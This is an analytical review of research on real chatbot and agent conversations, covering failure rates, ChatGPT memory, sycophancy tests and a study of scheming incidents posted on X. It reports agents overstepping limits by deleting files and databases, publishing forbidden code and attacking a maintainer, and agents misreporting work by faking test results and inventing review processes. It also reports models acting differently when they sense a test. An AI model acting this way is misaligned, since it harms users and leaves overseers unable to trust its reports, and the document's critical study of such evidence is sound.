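The replies in this sample came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 2023 and 2024. To estimate what has changed, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message each and tested the same messages on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. The researchers conclude that the vast majority of failures are still invisible and that the mix of types has stayed about the same.

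The fall is large enough that some of it is almost certainly real. Its size is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6 was again the judge, grading its own replies and those of a closely related model. Potts and Sudhof had argued that Claude could reliably find failures in WildChat because it was far more capable than the models it was judging, but that argument doesn't apply to models as capable as Claude.

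The 41.7% failure rate is also hard to reconcile with the 63% in the main sample. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, but if single-message conversations failed 41.7% of the time, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for the overall rate to reach 63%. The two rates may therefore not be comparable.

The experiment provides almost no evidence that failures are still invisible, because no user was there to read the new replies and complain about them. The finding about types is also limited, because a single exchange can hardly contain a drift, a death spiral or a partial recovery. The finding does suggest that off-target answers and confident errors remain among the main faults when newer models fail.

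The annotators marked 27.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies as giving more than the user had asked for, compared with 17.2% of the original replies. But Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 barely agreed on what counted as too much (kappa = .10), so the increase may reflect how the annotators judged the replies rather than a real difference between them.

### Did assistants complete what people asked?

Yan and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to list each thing a user wanted from a ShareChat conversation and classify whether the assistant had completed it fully, partly or not at all. By this measure, Claude fully completed 88% of requests, ChatGPT 83% and Gemini 77%. Perplexity had the lowest rate, at 67%.

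These rates measure something different from the 63% failure rate in WildChat, which looks much worse. Under the judge's instructions, given in an appendix to the study, a request could count as complete if the user said thanks or the exchange reached a logical conclusion. The instructions also included correct information as a criterion, but a small model without a search tool would often be unable to tell whether information was correct. A confidence trap could therefore be counted as a completed request. People may also have been more likely to share conversations that went well.

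Three of the researchers checked the judge on 133 requests from 64 English conversations, and it matched their agreed verdict 87.4% of the time. The five-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT is smaller than the judge's 12.6% error rate. The gap could still be real if the judge made similar mistakes on both, but 64 conversations across five products are too few to tell whether it did.

People also used the products for different tasks. Information seeking made up 63.3% of Perplexity's requests and 34.2% of ChatGPT's, while Claude had the highest proportion of requests for technical help. Yan and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's answers often serve as a step in someone's research, which might explain why so many were only partly complete. ShareChat contains fewer than a thousand Claude conversations, so a few unusual users could also affect Claude's score.

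A scripted test would compare the products more fairly, because the tester could send each one the same requests. The shared conversations are more useful for choosing those requests, because they show what people send to each product, including some things a tester might not think of. For example, some users pasted in an article or a message without saying what they wanted done with it, and the judge often made mistakes in these cases.

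### What the assistants cited

ShareChat preserves citations from only two of its five assistants, Grok and Perplexity, which drew on quite different sources. Grok cited X, the social network it is built into, 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. Most of its other leading sources were established news outlets. Perplexity cited English Wikipedia most often (2,919 times), followed by Reddit (1,642) and the US National Institutes of Health (1,339).

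Yan and colleagues describe these as two retrieval strategies, one favouring recent material and the other authority and breadth. The users' questions could explain part of the difference, since someone who opens Grok from X may be asking about a post there. A scripted test with identical questions would separate each assistant's choice of sources from its users' interests. The real conversations show what information people in the collection received and how much of it came from social media posts.

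Neither set of counts measures whether a cited page supports the claim beside it. An auditor could open the links to check, although a post on X may no longer be available.

Assistants also often refer to sources without identifying them. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, assistants appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority in 31.9% of answers, while 1.33% of answers contained a written-out web address. The researchers found these appeals by searching for set phrases, and a small check suggested that a third of the matches were wrong. Correcting for that lowers the figure to about 21%, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address.

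This comparison overstates how often users had nothing to check, because ShareChat is missing ChatGPT's citations. Even for Perplexity, whose sources ShareChat preserves, 39.8% of the replies that seemed to cite something had no source in the data. An auditor can't tell from the record whether Perplexity omitted the source or it was lost during collection.

Testers could measure this better with a script that puts questions to the live products and saves everything on the screen, but they would still need real conversations to learn how users react. Biswas and Lin found that users were somewhat more likely to question answers that invoked an authority than other answers, so invoking one didn't simply remove users' doubts.

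### What ChatGPT stored about its users

A shared link shows one conversation, but an exported history can also show what the assistant saved for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, about five eighths of them in Europe and a third in the United States. The exports recorded a short system message when ChatGPT saved something to memory, and the researchers used these messages to find 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

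The study reports that ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without being asked. It counted an entry as requested only if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory", and 84 entries met this test. But a request such as "from now on, call me Sam" contains none of those phrases. The examples the study gives are also all in English, although many donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The true share of unrequested entries is therefore probably below 96%, but the search would have had to miss hundreds of requests for the share to be much lower.

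OpenAI's policy allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unprompted, but said that it should not save sensitive ones, such as health information, unless the user asked. GPT-4o labelled the entries using definitions from the GDPR:

| What the entry contained | Share of entries | Share of the 65 users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, such as a name or job | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or sexual orientation | 7% | 54% |
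| A psychological description | 52% | 97% |

The middle row is the most serious because it suggests that ChatGPT often broke OpenAI's rule. It contains 151 entries, most of them about health. The labels are rough, so the exact share is uncertain. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on the two legal categories only about 74% of the time.

Most of the entries classed as "psychological description" were less intrusive than that term sounds. The category included any wish, plan, belief or feeling, and 73% of its entries recorded a wish or preference, which could be as ordinary as wanting a vegetarian recipe. Some entries were far more personal, such as one recording that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions.

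The study also examined whether the entries were true to what people had said. Its headline figure is that 84% were directly grounded in the user's own context. According to the methods section of the workshop version, this figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, not the share of entries that were accurate. That history included earlier memory entries, so a mistaken entry could make a later one look well founded.

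In a second check, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries repeated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were reasonable inferences, and 9% were weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same kind of inference could lead ChatGPT to record that a user is ill when they were asking on behalf of a sick friend. Some entries with low ratings may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

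A tester could mention an illness from a new account and check whether ChatGPT saved it. That could show that ChatGPT stored sensitive details without being asked. Only real histories could show how many such details had built up about ordinary users, or that more than half of the users with any saved entries had at least one containing specially protected information.

### How ChatGPT's memory has changed since

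These results describe saved entries, which are no longer the main way ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced that ChatGPT would also draw on all of a user's past conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI began introducing Dreaming V3, which updates memories automatically in the background, first for paying users in the United States. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026), the old entries often went out of date or contradicted each other.

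Users can now read a summary of what ChatGPT has saved about them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a page divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, where users can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. OpenAI judges the new system by whether it carries useful context forward, follows stated preferences and stays current. These criteria don't cover whether it leaves out sensitive details.

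The change may make the study harder to repeat. The researchers found each entry through a message in a conversation, so they could also see what the user had just said. If ChatGPT now forms memories between conversations, there may be no such message. Auditors could ask donors for a copy of the summary page along with their history, but they would have to work out which conversation each statement came from.

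### How donors' use changed over almost three years

The 80 histories came from InVivoGPT, in which Karnam and colleagues used data from 300 donors to study how ChatGPT use develops. They used GPT-4o to label about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025. On a sample of 50 conversations, its labels matched human labels 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the question.

Health was the most common topic (10.1% of conversations), followed by finance (9.4%), role-play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). Compared with GPT-3.5 conversations, GPT-4o conversations were a third more likely to be about health, nearly three times as likely to involve role-play, and half as likely to be about programming. Donors also used ChatGPT for a wider range of topics over time.

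Karnam and colleagues interpret this as people coming to rely on ChatGPT for more of their lives, but it could also reflect who was using ChatGPT. The data from the early months come only from early adopters, who may have been more interested in programming than donors who joined later. Comparing the same donors in 2023 and 2025 would help separate the two explanations.

The share of active donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. This measure is sensitive to labelling errors. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 1% of exchanges as companionship, someone with 100 exchanges in a month would have a 63% chance of being counted by mistake, and heavier use would raise that chance. The average share of a donor's exchanges that involved companionship, which avoids this problem, rose less, from 5.7% to 9.1%.

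The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language rose from about 30% to 60%, while the share of donors' messages that addressed it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. The researchers counted the word "I" as human-like language, along with expressions such as "I am glad", so many of the ChatGPT messages they counted would not have misled anyone about what it is.

Donors also followed ChatGPT's suggestions about what to do next more often. They followed at least one in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% by the end of the period. The researchers call this steering, but their definition includes answering a follow-up question. A user who replies "Leeds" when ChatGPT asks which city they live in has been steered only very weakly. An auditor concerned about users' autonomy would need to separate such questions from suggestions that changed what the person set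 out to do.

A scripted test could have detected the changes in ChatGPT's language and suggestions. It would also have given clearer evidence about their cause, because sending identical messages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could have ruled out changes in users' questions as the cause. But it could not have shown that people were bringing more of their health questions to ChatGPT, or how often they accepted its suggestions.

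Researchers also needed real histories to see how people used the voice feature. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken exchanges, compared with 13.7% of other exchanges. Speaking may encourage people to do this, or people who want company may prefer to talk. Researchers could find out which by randomly assigning volunteers to speak or type and comparing what they say.

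## Can transcripts posted on social media reveal misbehaving AI agents?

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out tasks, such as editing files, sending emails or running commands on someone's computer, often over many steps. WildChat and ShareChat consist mostly of ordinary chats, so they are a poor place to look for misbehaving agents. But people whose agent has deleted their files often post a screenshot on social media to complain or warn others.

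In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posted transcripts that showed scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users don't intend. They found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded the project.

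### From three million posts to 698 incidents

To enter the collection, a post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, such as "sabotage" or "yikes", and include an image or a share link. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, but was instructed to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. A post needed a score of at least 5, meaning that it showed clear evidence and that scheming-related behaviour seemed more likely than an ordinary error. Finally, the team merged posts about the same event.

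| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening by a cheap model | 183,420 posts |
| Score of 5 or more from Claude | 895 posts |
| Merging of duplicates | 698 incidents |

The 183,420 posts may not all be transcripts, although the study's abstract calls them that. At that stage, a cheap model had only flagged them as possibly relevant, and an image on X can be a joke or an advert. Fewer than one in 200 of the posts later scored 5.

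The team counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert as well as full scheming, so an agent that openly deleted files against instructions qualified. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. With a cut-off of 6, the total would have been 182.

People read only a small part of this material. Two experts scored 52 posts, and the team tested nine models on the same posts. The experts' agreement with each other was .70 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Of the nine models, Claude agreed most with the experts' joint score, at .77. But the team had chosen the 52 posts partly because they contained good examples, so the test doesn't measure how often Claude wrongly accepts an ordinary post. If it did so only once in 400 posts, about half of the 895 would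 be false alarms.

The researchers also read the highest-scoring incidents and looked into the background of some. They write that they manually checked the largest groups of duplicates, though they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software they used for "manual review".

Merging duplicates made a big difference, because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single agent that had removed hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Some duplicates seem to remain. The team counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although its own notes describe one as a later report of a database deletion and another as a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and both events were already on the list. The database deletion appears to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The monthly figures therefore depend on when people posted, which may be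 long after an agent misbehaved.

### What the agents did

Agents deleted databases and files, published code after users had forbidden it, and gave themselves unauthorized access. The most common deception was pretending to have done work. Some agents invented results for tests they had never run. Over several months, Grok told a user that human reviewers were considering the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia, and it provided ticket numbers and deadlines, but no such review process existed.

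Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to widely used software. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the software's maintainers, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, and the researchers accept that incompetence may explain the worst losses better than scheming. One agent, told to clear a cache, erased an entire drive that held years of photographs. A transcript of that session shows the deletion but can't show whether the agent misunderstood the request.

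The evidence for several incidents comes partly from what the AI wrote after the user confronted it. One agent "admitted" that it had recommended a technical design because that design would keep the agent in control. A sycophantic assistant may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true, so such confessions are weak evidence of motive. A deleted file is better evidence of misbehavior because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

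### Why the count rose

The team found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32. Common Dreams reported in March 2026 that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October. "As often" describes a rate, but the researchers didn't know how many sessions people had run. The invented figures below show four ways to arrive at a count.

| Situation | Agent sessions | Sessions that go wrong | Share of those that users post | Posts |
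|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 |
| Later: more use, better behaviour | 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 6.5% | 325 |
| Later: worse behaviour | 1 million | 1 in 200 | 6.5% | 325 |
| Later: more posting | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 32.5% | 325 |

In the second row, agents have become half as likely to misbehave, but people run ten times as many sessions, so the count has risen fivefold. Someone who saw only the number of posts could not tell this apart from the other two explanations.

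Wider use of AI agents could plausibly explain at least part of the rise. Companies and developers released several new agent products during the study, including the open-source framework OpenClaw in November 2025. An expert quoted in Common Dreams argued that the marketing of AI would also lead people to use it for riskier tasks, which could produce more incidents even if the models stayed the same.

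Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to adjust for changes in how much people were posting. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, but the number of incidents rose far more. The share of screened posts that became incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61%.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. Without any adjustment, incidents grew by about 47% a month. With adjustment for both kinds of post, the published coefficient corresponds to growth of about 27% a month. Over the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, that rate would multiply incidents by about 2.6 rather than nearly five.

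These adjustments account fairly well for a general increase in talk about AI. False alarms are also unlikely to explain the rise, because they should have grown roughly in line with the number of posts Claude read. A change of annotator did not cause it either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the team must have gone back and scored the autumn's posts with the same model.

But the adjustments don't account for growth in the use of agents. The number of people using agents could rise tenfold and still be a small minority of those who post about AI, so the two comparison figures would hardly change. Greater attention to the subject could also have led people to recognise misbehaviour more often and document it better, which would raise their posts' scores. The search terms may have added to the rise too. They include OpenClaw, so the team chose at least some of them after the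 study period had begun, and using later vocabulary would make later incidents easier to find.

The researchers accept that they can't separate these causes. To do so, they would need at least the number of agent sessions each month, which the companies hold.

### The count since March

The Centre now tracks these posts continuously through its Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The increase made headlines, such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But the counts have not risen steadily since the study ended. July's figure was slightly below the 319 incidents of February and March, and June's was about half that. If Sina's total of 1,664 incidents for 2026 runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 each,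 so July's increase followed an unusually low count in June.

Agents were also prominent in the news in July. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers OpenAI and Anthropic models that had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. People who read such stories may look more closely at their own agents and be more willing to post what they find. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's own warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public.

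### Is the transcript genuine?

Anyone can edit a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of the result. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the user cropped out the message asking the agent to play a villain. Even a full screenshot may not show instructions the user saved in the settings or wrote into the agent's system prompt.

The team told Claude to mark down jokes, promotions and posts with unclear context. Claude saw only the post and its images, so it could judge whether a transcript was plausible but not whether it was real. A careful forger would make a fake transcript plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that some incidents may be fake. They compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects patients' reports of reactions to medicines and is useful even though nobody can confirm every report. This comparison is a good argument for using posts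 to decide what to investigate, but a weaker one for treating each post as an established case.

An auditor who wants to rely on a particular case can look for better evidence. The table ranks the main checks from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it can add | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by the company from its records | The exact text, the model version and any hidden instructions | The company may refuse to answer or deny something embarrassing |
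| System logs, such as a server's records | What the agent did and when | Whoever controls the machine may be able to edit them |
| Share link | The conversation as the company's own site displays it | Saved instructions and memory may be missing, and the user can delete the page |
| Full export | The user's other conversations, which may explain this one | The user can edit the file before handing it over |
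| Interview with the user | What the user wanted and what happened next | The user may misremember or lie |

The company is the first source to check because it may hold a record of the model's full input that the user could not have altered. Its confirmation is most convincing when it damages the company, as when OpenAI told Adler that ChatGPT could not have started the review it promised Brooks. A denial without evidence is much less convincing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents of models acting deceptively (summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). Outsiders may therefore find it easier to get some cases confirmed.

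Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that share links can't be faked. This is nearly true of the text, though hidden instructions may have shaped it. Many agents work in coding tools or on a command line rather than in a chat window, so the user may only have a screenshot to offer.

Several pieces of evidence together can make a strong case that an agent misbehaved. Shambaugh published his own account of the blog post attacking him, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to make such an attack. The owner could have edited the prompt before releasing it, but few cases on X come with even this much evidence.

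### What news-based databases miss

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD draw heavily on news reports. Journalists write about deaths and large losses, but seldom about an agent that lied to one programmer about a bug. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents in the Centre's study. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026, fewer than the Observatory recorded in June alone. The two use different standards for what counts as an incident, so the comparison shows how little their coverage overlaps, not which is more accurate. The OECD's monitor put the Observatory's 300-plus incidents from July into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

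Posts on X can also appear within minutes of an incident, while a news-based database may take weeks or months to add it. They can reveal behaviour that researchers had not thought to look for. In some posts, Gemini's displayed reasoning showed it treating an ordinary request as a test and changing its answer to fit, so evaluation awareness may affect some real conversations too.

A smaller catalogue can describe each case in more depth. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how it hid what it had done. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, but an agent that had erased the evidence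 would probably not be in the catalogue.

### Agents that nobody is watching

An incident appears on X only if someone recognizes that something went wrong and is free to post about it. Programmers often can't publish what happens on their employer's systems, and people who don't use X are missing. The team also told Claude to discount posts by users who seemed paranoid or who were role-playing with the AI about its consciousness. This instruction removes many false reports of scheming, but it would also remove most conversations like those in the Stanford logs.

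The largest gap in transcripts posted on social media is agents that run without supervision. While monitoring network traffic on 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills. There was no customer who could have posted a screenshot. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI could calculate a rate because it knew the total number of runs, whereas the Observatory has no such total. But the 8% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some safety filters for the test.

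Even misbehaviour on a public website can go unreported for months. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They were impersonating one of its administrators by late May 2026, but the public only learned of this around the start of September. OpenAI seems to have known much earlier.

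Companies can search records that no user ever sees. *'Be transparent only if asked'* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports on notes that OpenAI's misbehaving agents left in their transcripts. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these may be milder than the Observatory's incidents, so the two totals aren't comparable. But a search of X can't find an episode inside a company unless someone there makes it public.

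## What did controlled tests miss, and does replaying real conversations recover it?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update beforehand, and it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why it released the model anyway.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

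OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering users, the new version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although other researchers had published a sycophancy test in 2023. Some expert testers felt that the update's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users.

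The trial was a weak check because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also added such ratings to the reward signals used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training makes the model flatter more, and the trial results then look like an improvement. OpenAI thinks that adding the ratings, together with several other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

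OpenAI also said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems of this kind.

### Three ways to miss a failure

Controlled tests sometimes miss a failure because nobody is testing for it, as happened with the GPT-4o update and with calculator hacking, which appeared in GPT-5.1. To find such failures, Sheahan had models search ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and work out what ChatGPT had done wrong. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with nearly the same offer of further help. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with an Excel macro that deleted rows of the user's data.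 Testers could easily have written a test for either fault if they had thought of it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. But this method is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, which tends to improve people's mood.

Testers may also look for the right behaviour but underestimate how often it occurs. In the quarrel test by Wang and colleagues, for example, an auditor who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only through the API would have reported about half as much sycophancy as there was in the chat product.

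Other failures depend on conditions that tests leave out, such as memory or months of use. Most tests start a new conversation with nothing in memory, but Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT lasted three weeks. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so in general. A tester could fill an account with invented memories, but would need real histories to know what to put in them.

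Controlled tests found one serious problem before the Stanford team first published its analysis of real logs in March 2026. In August 2025, *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) tested models on simulated people with symptoms of psychosis and documented worrying replies. Another team followed in September with a fully simulated benchmark on which many models confirmed delusions, according to *DelusionEval*. However, newspapers had described real cases by June 2025, so the test designers could already have known what to look for. Hua also chose some characters to bring out the worst behaviour, which helps show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

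### How DelusionEval replays real conversations

A replay test gives a model the opening part of a real conversation and records its reply. *DelusionEval* does this with logs from 18 of the 19 people in the Stanford study.

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, they ranked the windows by how often the behaviour appeared and usually kept the top tenth. They then used GPT-5.1 to select windows that made sense without the rest of the conversation. Eight team members read these and, for each behaviour, kept up to 50 that clearly showed it. This left 589 different conversation histories, some used for more than one behaviour.

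A model under test writes a new reply at each of the user's turns. It first answers the user's opening message in the window. The researchers then discard that answer, show the model the original conversation up to the user's next message, and ask for another reply. GPT-5.1 scores every reply for the behaviour in question.

When real conversations are replayed, every model receives the same user messages, which makes comparisons fair. But no model can change the course of the conversation. Even if a model would have talked someone out of a belief at the second message, it still has to answer the tenth message in a transcript where the original chatbot kept agreeing.

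The researchers tested 16 models. The table shows how often seven of them displayed three of the behaviours. Each column uses only the windows chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
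| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Chatbots in the original logs | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were not always better either. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved as if it had a personal relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so an auditor who looked only at harmful behaviours would have rated it too highly.

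The larger Qwen model displayed its reasoning, which often contained the excuse that a reply was fiction or role-play. In one case, the model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love made it "alive".

### What longer context changed

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation before each window. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the window alone and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Only windows late in long conversations have that many earlier messages, so part of the rise may be because those conversations are harder.

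Longer conversations also contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, so the researchers adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Every 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4.

This is good evidence that short tests can make a model look safer than it would be late in a long conversation. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested five models on the same invented, escalating conversation history at three lengths. This design controls the content more tightly, but the study used only one conversation.

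### Why GPT-4o behaved better the second time

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies in DelusionEval's windows, but it behaved much better when the researchers reran it on the same conversations.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Acting as if in a relationship with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

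The researchers chose these windows because the original chatbot had misbehaved in them. That choice alone would produce a gap, so the gap doesn't prove that tests through the API badly underestimate what happens in ChatGPT.

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad reply 10% of the time, whatever the user writes. Out of 1,000 replies, about 100 are bad. If a researcher keeps only the messages that led to those 100 replies and runs the same chatbot on them again, about 10 of the new replies will be bad. The rate seems to fall from 100% to 10%, although the chatbot has not changed.

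In practice, some messages are harder to answer well than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 messages get a bad reply 55% of the time and the other 900 do so 5% of the time. The overall rate is still 10%, but 55 of the 100 bad replies now come from the hard messages. Running the chatbot again on the messages behind all 100 would produce about 32 or 33 bad replies. That is still a steep fall, but it is more than the 10 we would expect if all messages were equally hard, because the selected messages are harder than average.

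DelusionEval selected strongly for the behaviour it tested. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in an average of 21.2% of their messages in the full Stanford logs, but in 81.1% of their original replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour. When GPT-4o was run again on those windows, its rate was 45.4%.

Selection should also make good behaviour less common when windows chosen for it are replayed, and DelusionEval offers a small check of this. In windows chosen because the original chatbots discouraged violence, they did so in 19.1% of replies, but GPT-4o did so in 7.2% on replay. If the API version were simply better behaved than ChatGPT, this figure should have risen. The evidence is thin, though, because those windows came from only four people, and the discouragement of self-harm barely changed.

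### What the rerun left out

The model in the rerun also had no ChatGPT system prompt, no memory of earlier conversations and nothing from before the window. It may have been a different version of GPT-4o from the one in the original conversations, because the researchers used a version dated 20 November 2024 and OpenAI made five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025. About a quarter of the original replies in the windows came from models the researchers could not identify.

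*DelusionEval* concludes that its test may underestimate bad behaviour in some real products. That is possible, but in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than on the ChatGPT website. If the absence of the product layers had the same effect in *DelusionEval*, it would have made the rerun look worse, and selection would have to explain more than the whole gap.

Outsiders can't easily work out the effect of these layers by trying to recreate them. Wang and colleagues added circulated system prompts, which hardly helped, and changed the settings that control how random a model's output is, which made no significant difference to accuracy. More reasoning affected accuracy in only one of the eight combinations they tried. They had also switched off memory and, where possible, tools, so their results exclude any effect of those.

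Rankings also don't carry over reliably from the API to the product. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each of nine benchmarks, through both the API and the chat product. The average correlation between the two rankings was .52, where 1 would mean an identical order. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). The rankings agreed least where the systems' scores were close, so a replay through the API is more trustworthy when it finds a large difference, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in DelusionEval.

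Researchers could separate the two causes by randomly sampling replies from the logs, labelling them, and rerunning the same model at those points. Selection could not explain a gap between the original and new replies, so any gap would have to come from the model version or the missing layers. OpenAI has run a test of this kind on its own conversations.

### Replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations

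Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They then ran the same checks on real conversations with that model.

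When the rate of a category of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models fail, got it right in 7 of 13, close to chance. Those prompts overrepresent the weaknesses of old models, so they may be weak evidence about a new one.

For GPT-5.4, though, the replays did no better than a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That forecast was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. The replays' largest error was on calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as they had predicted.

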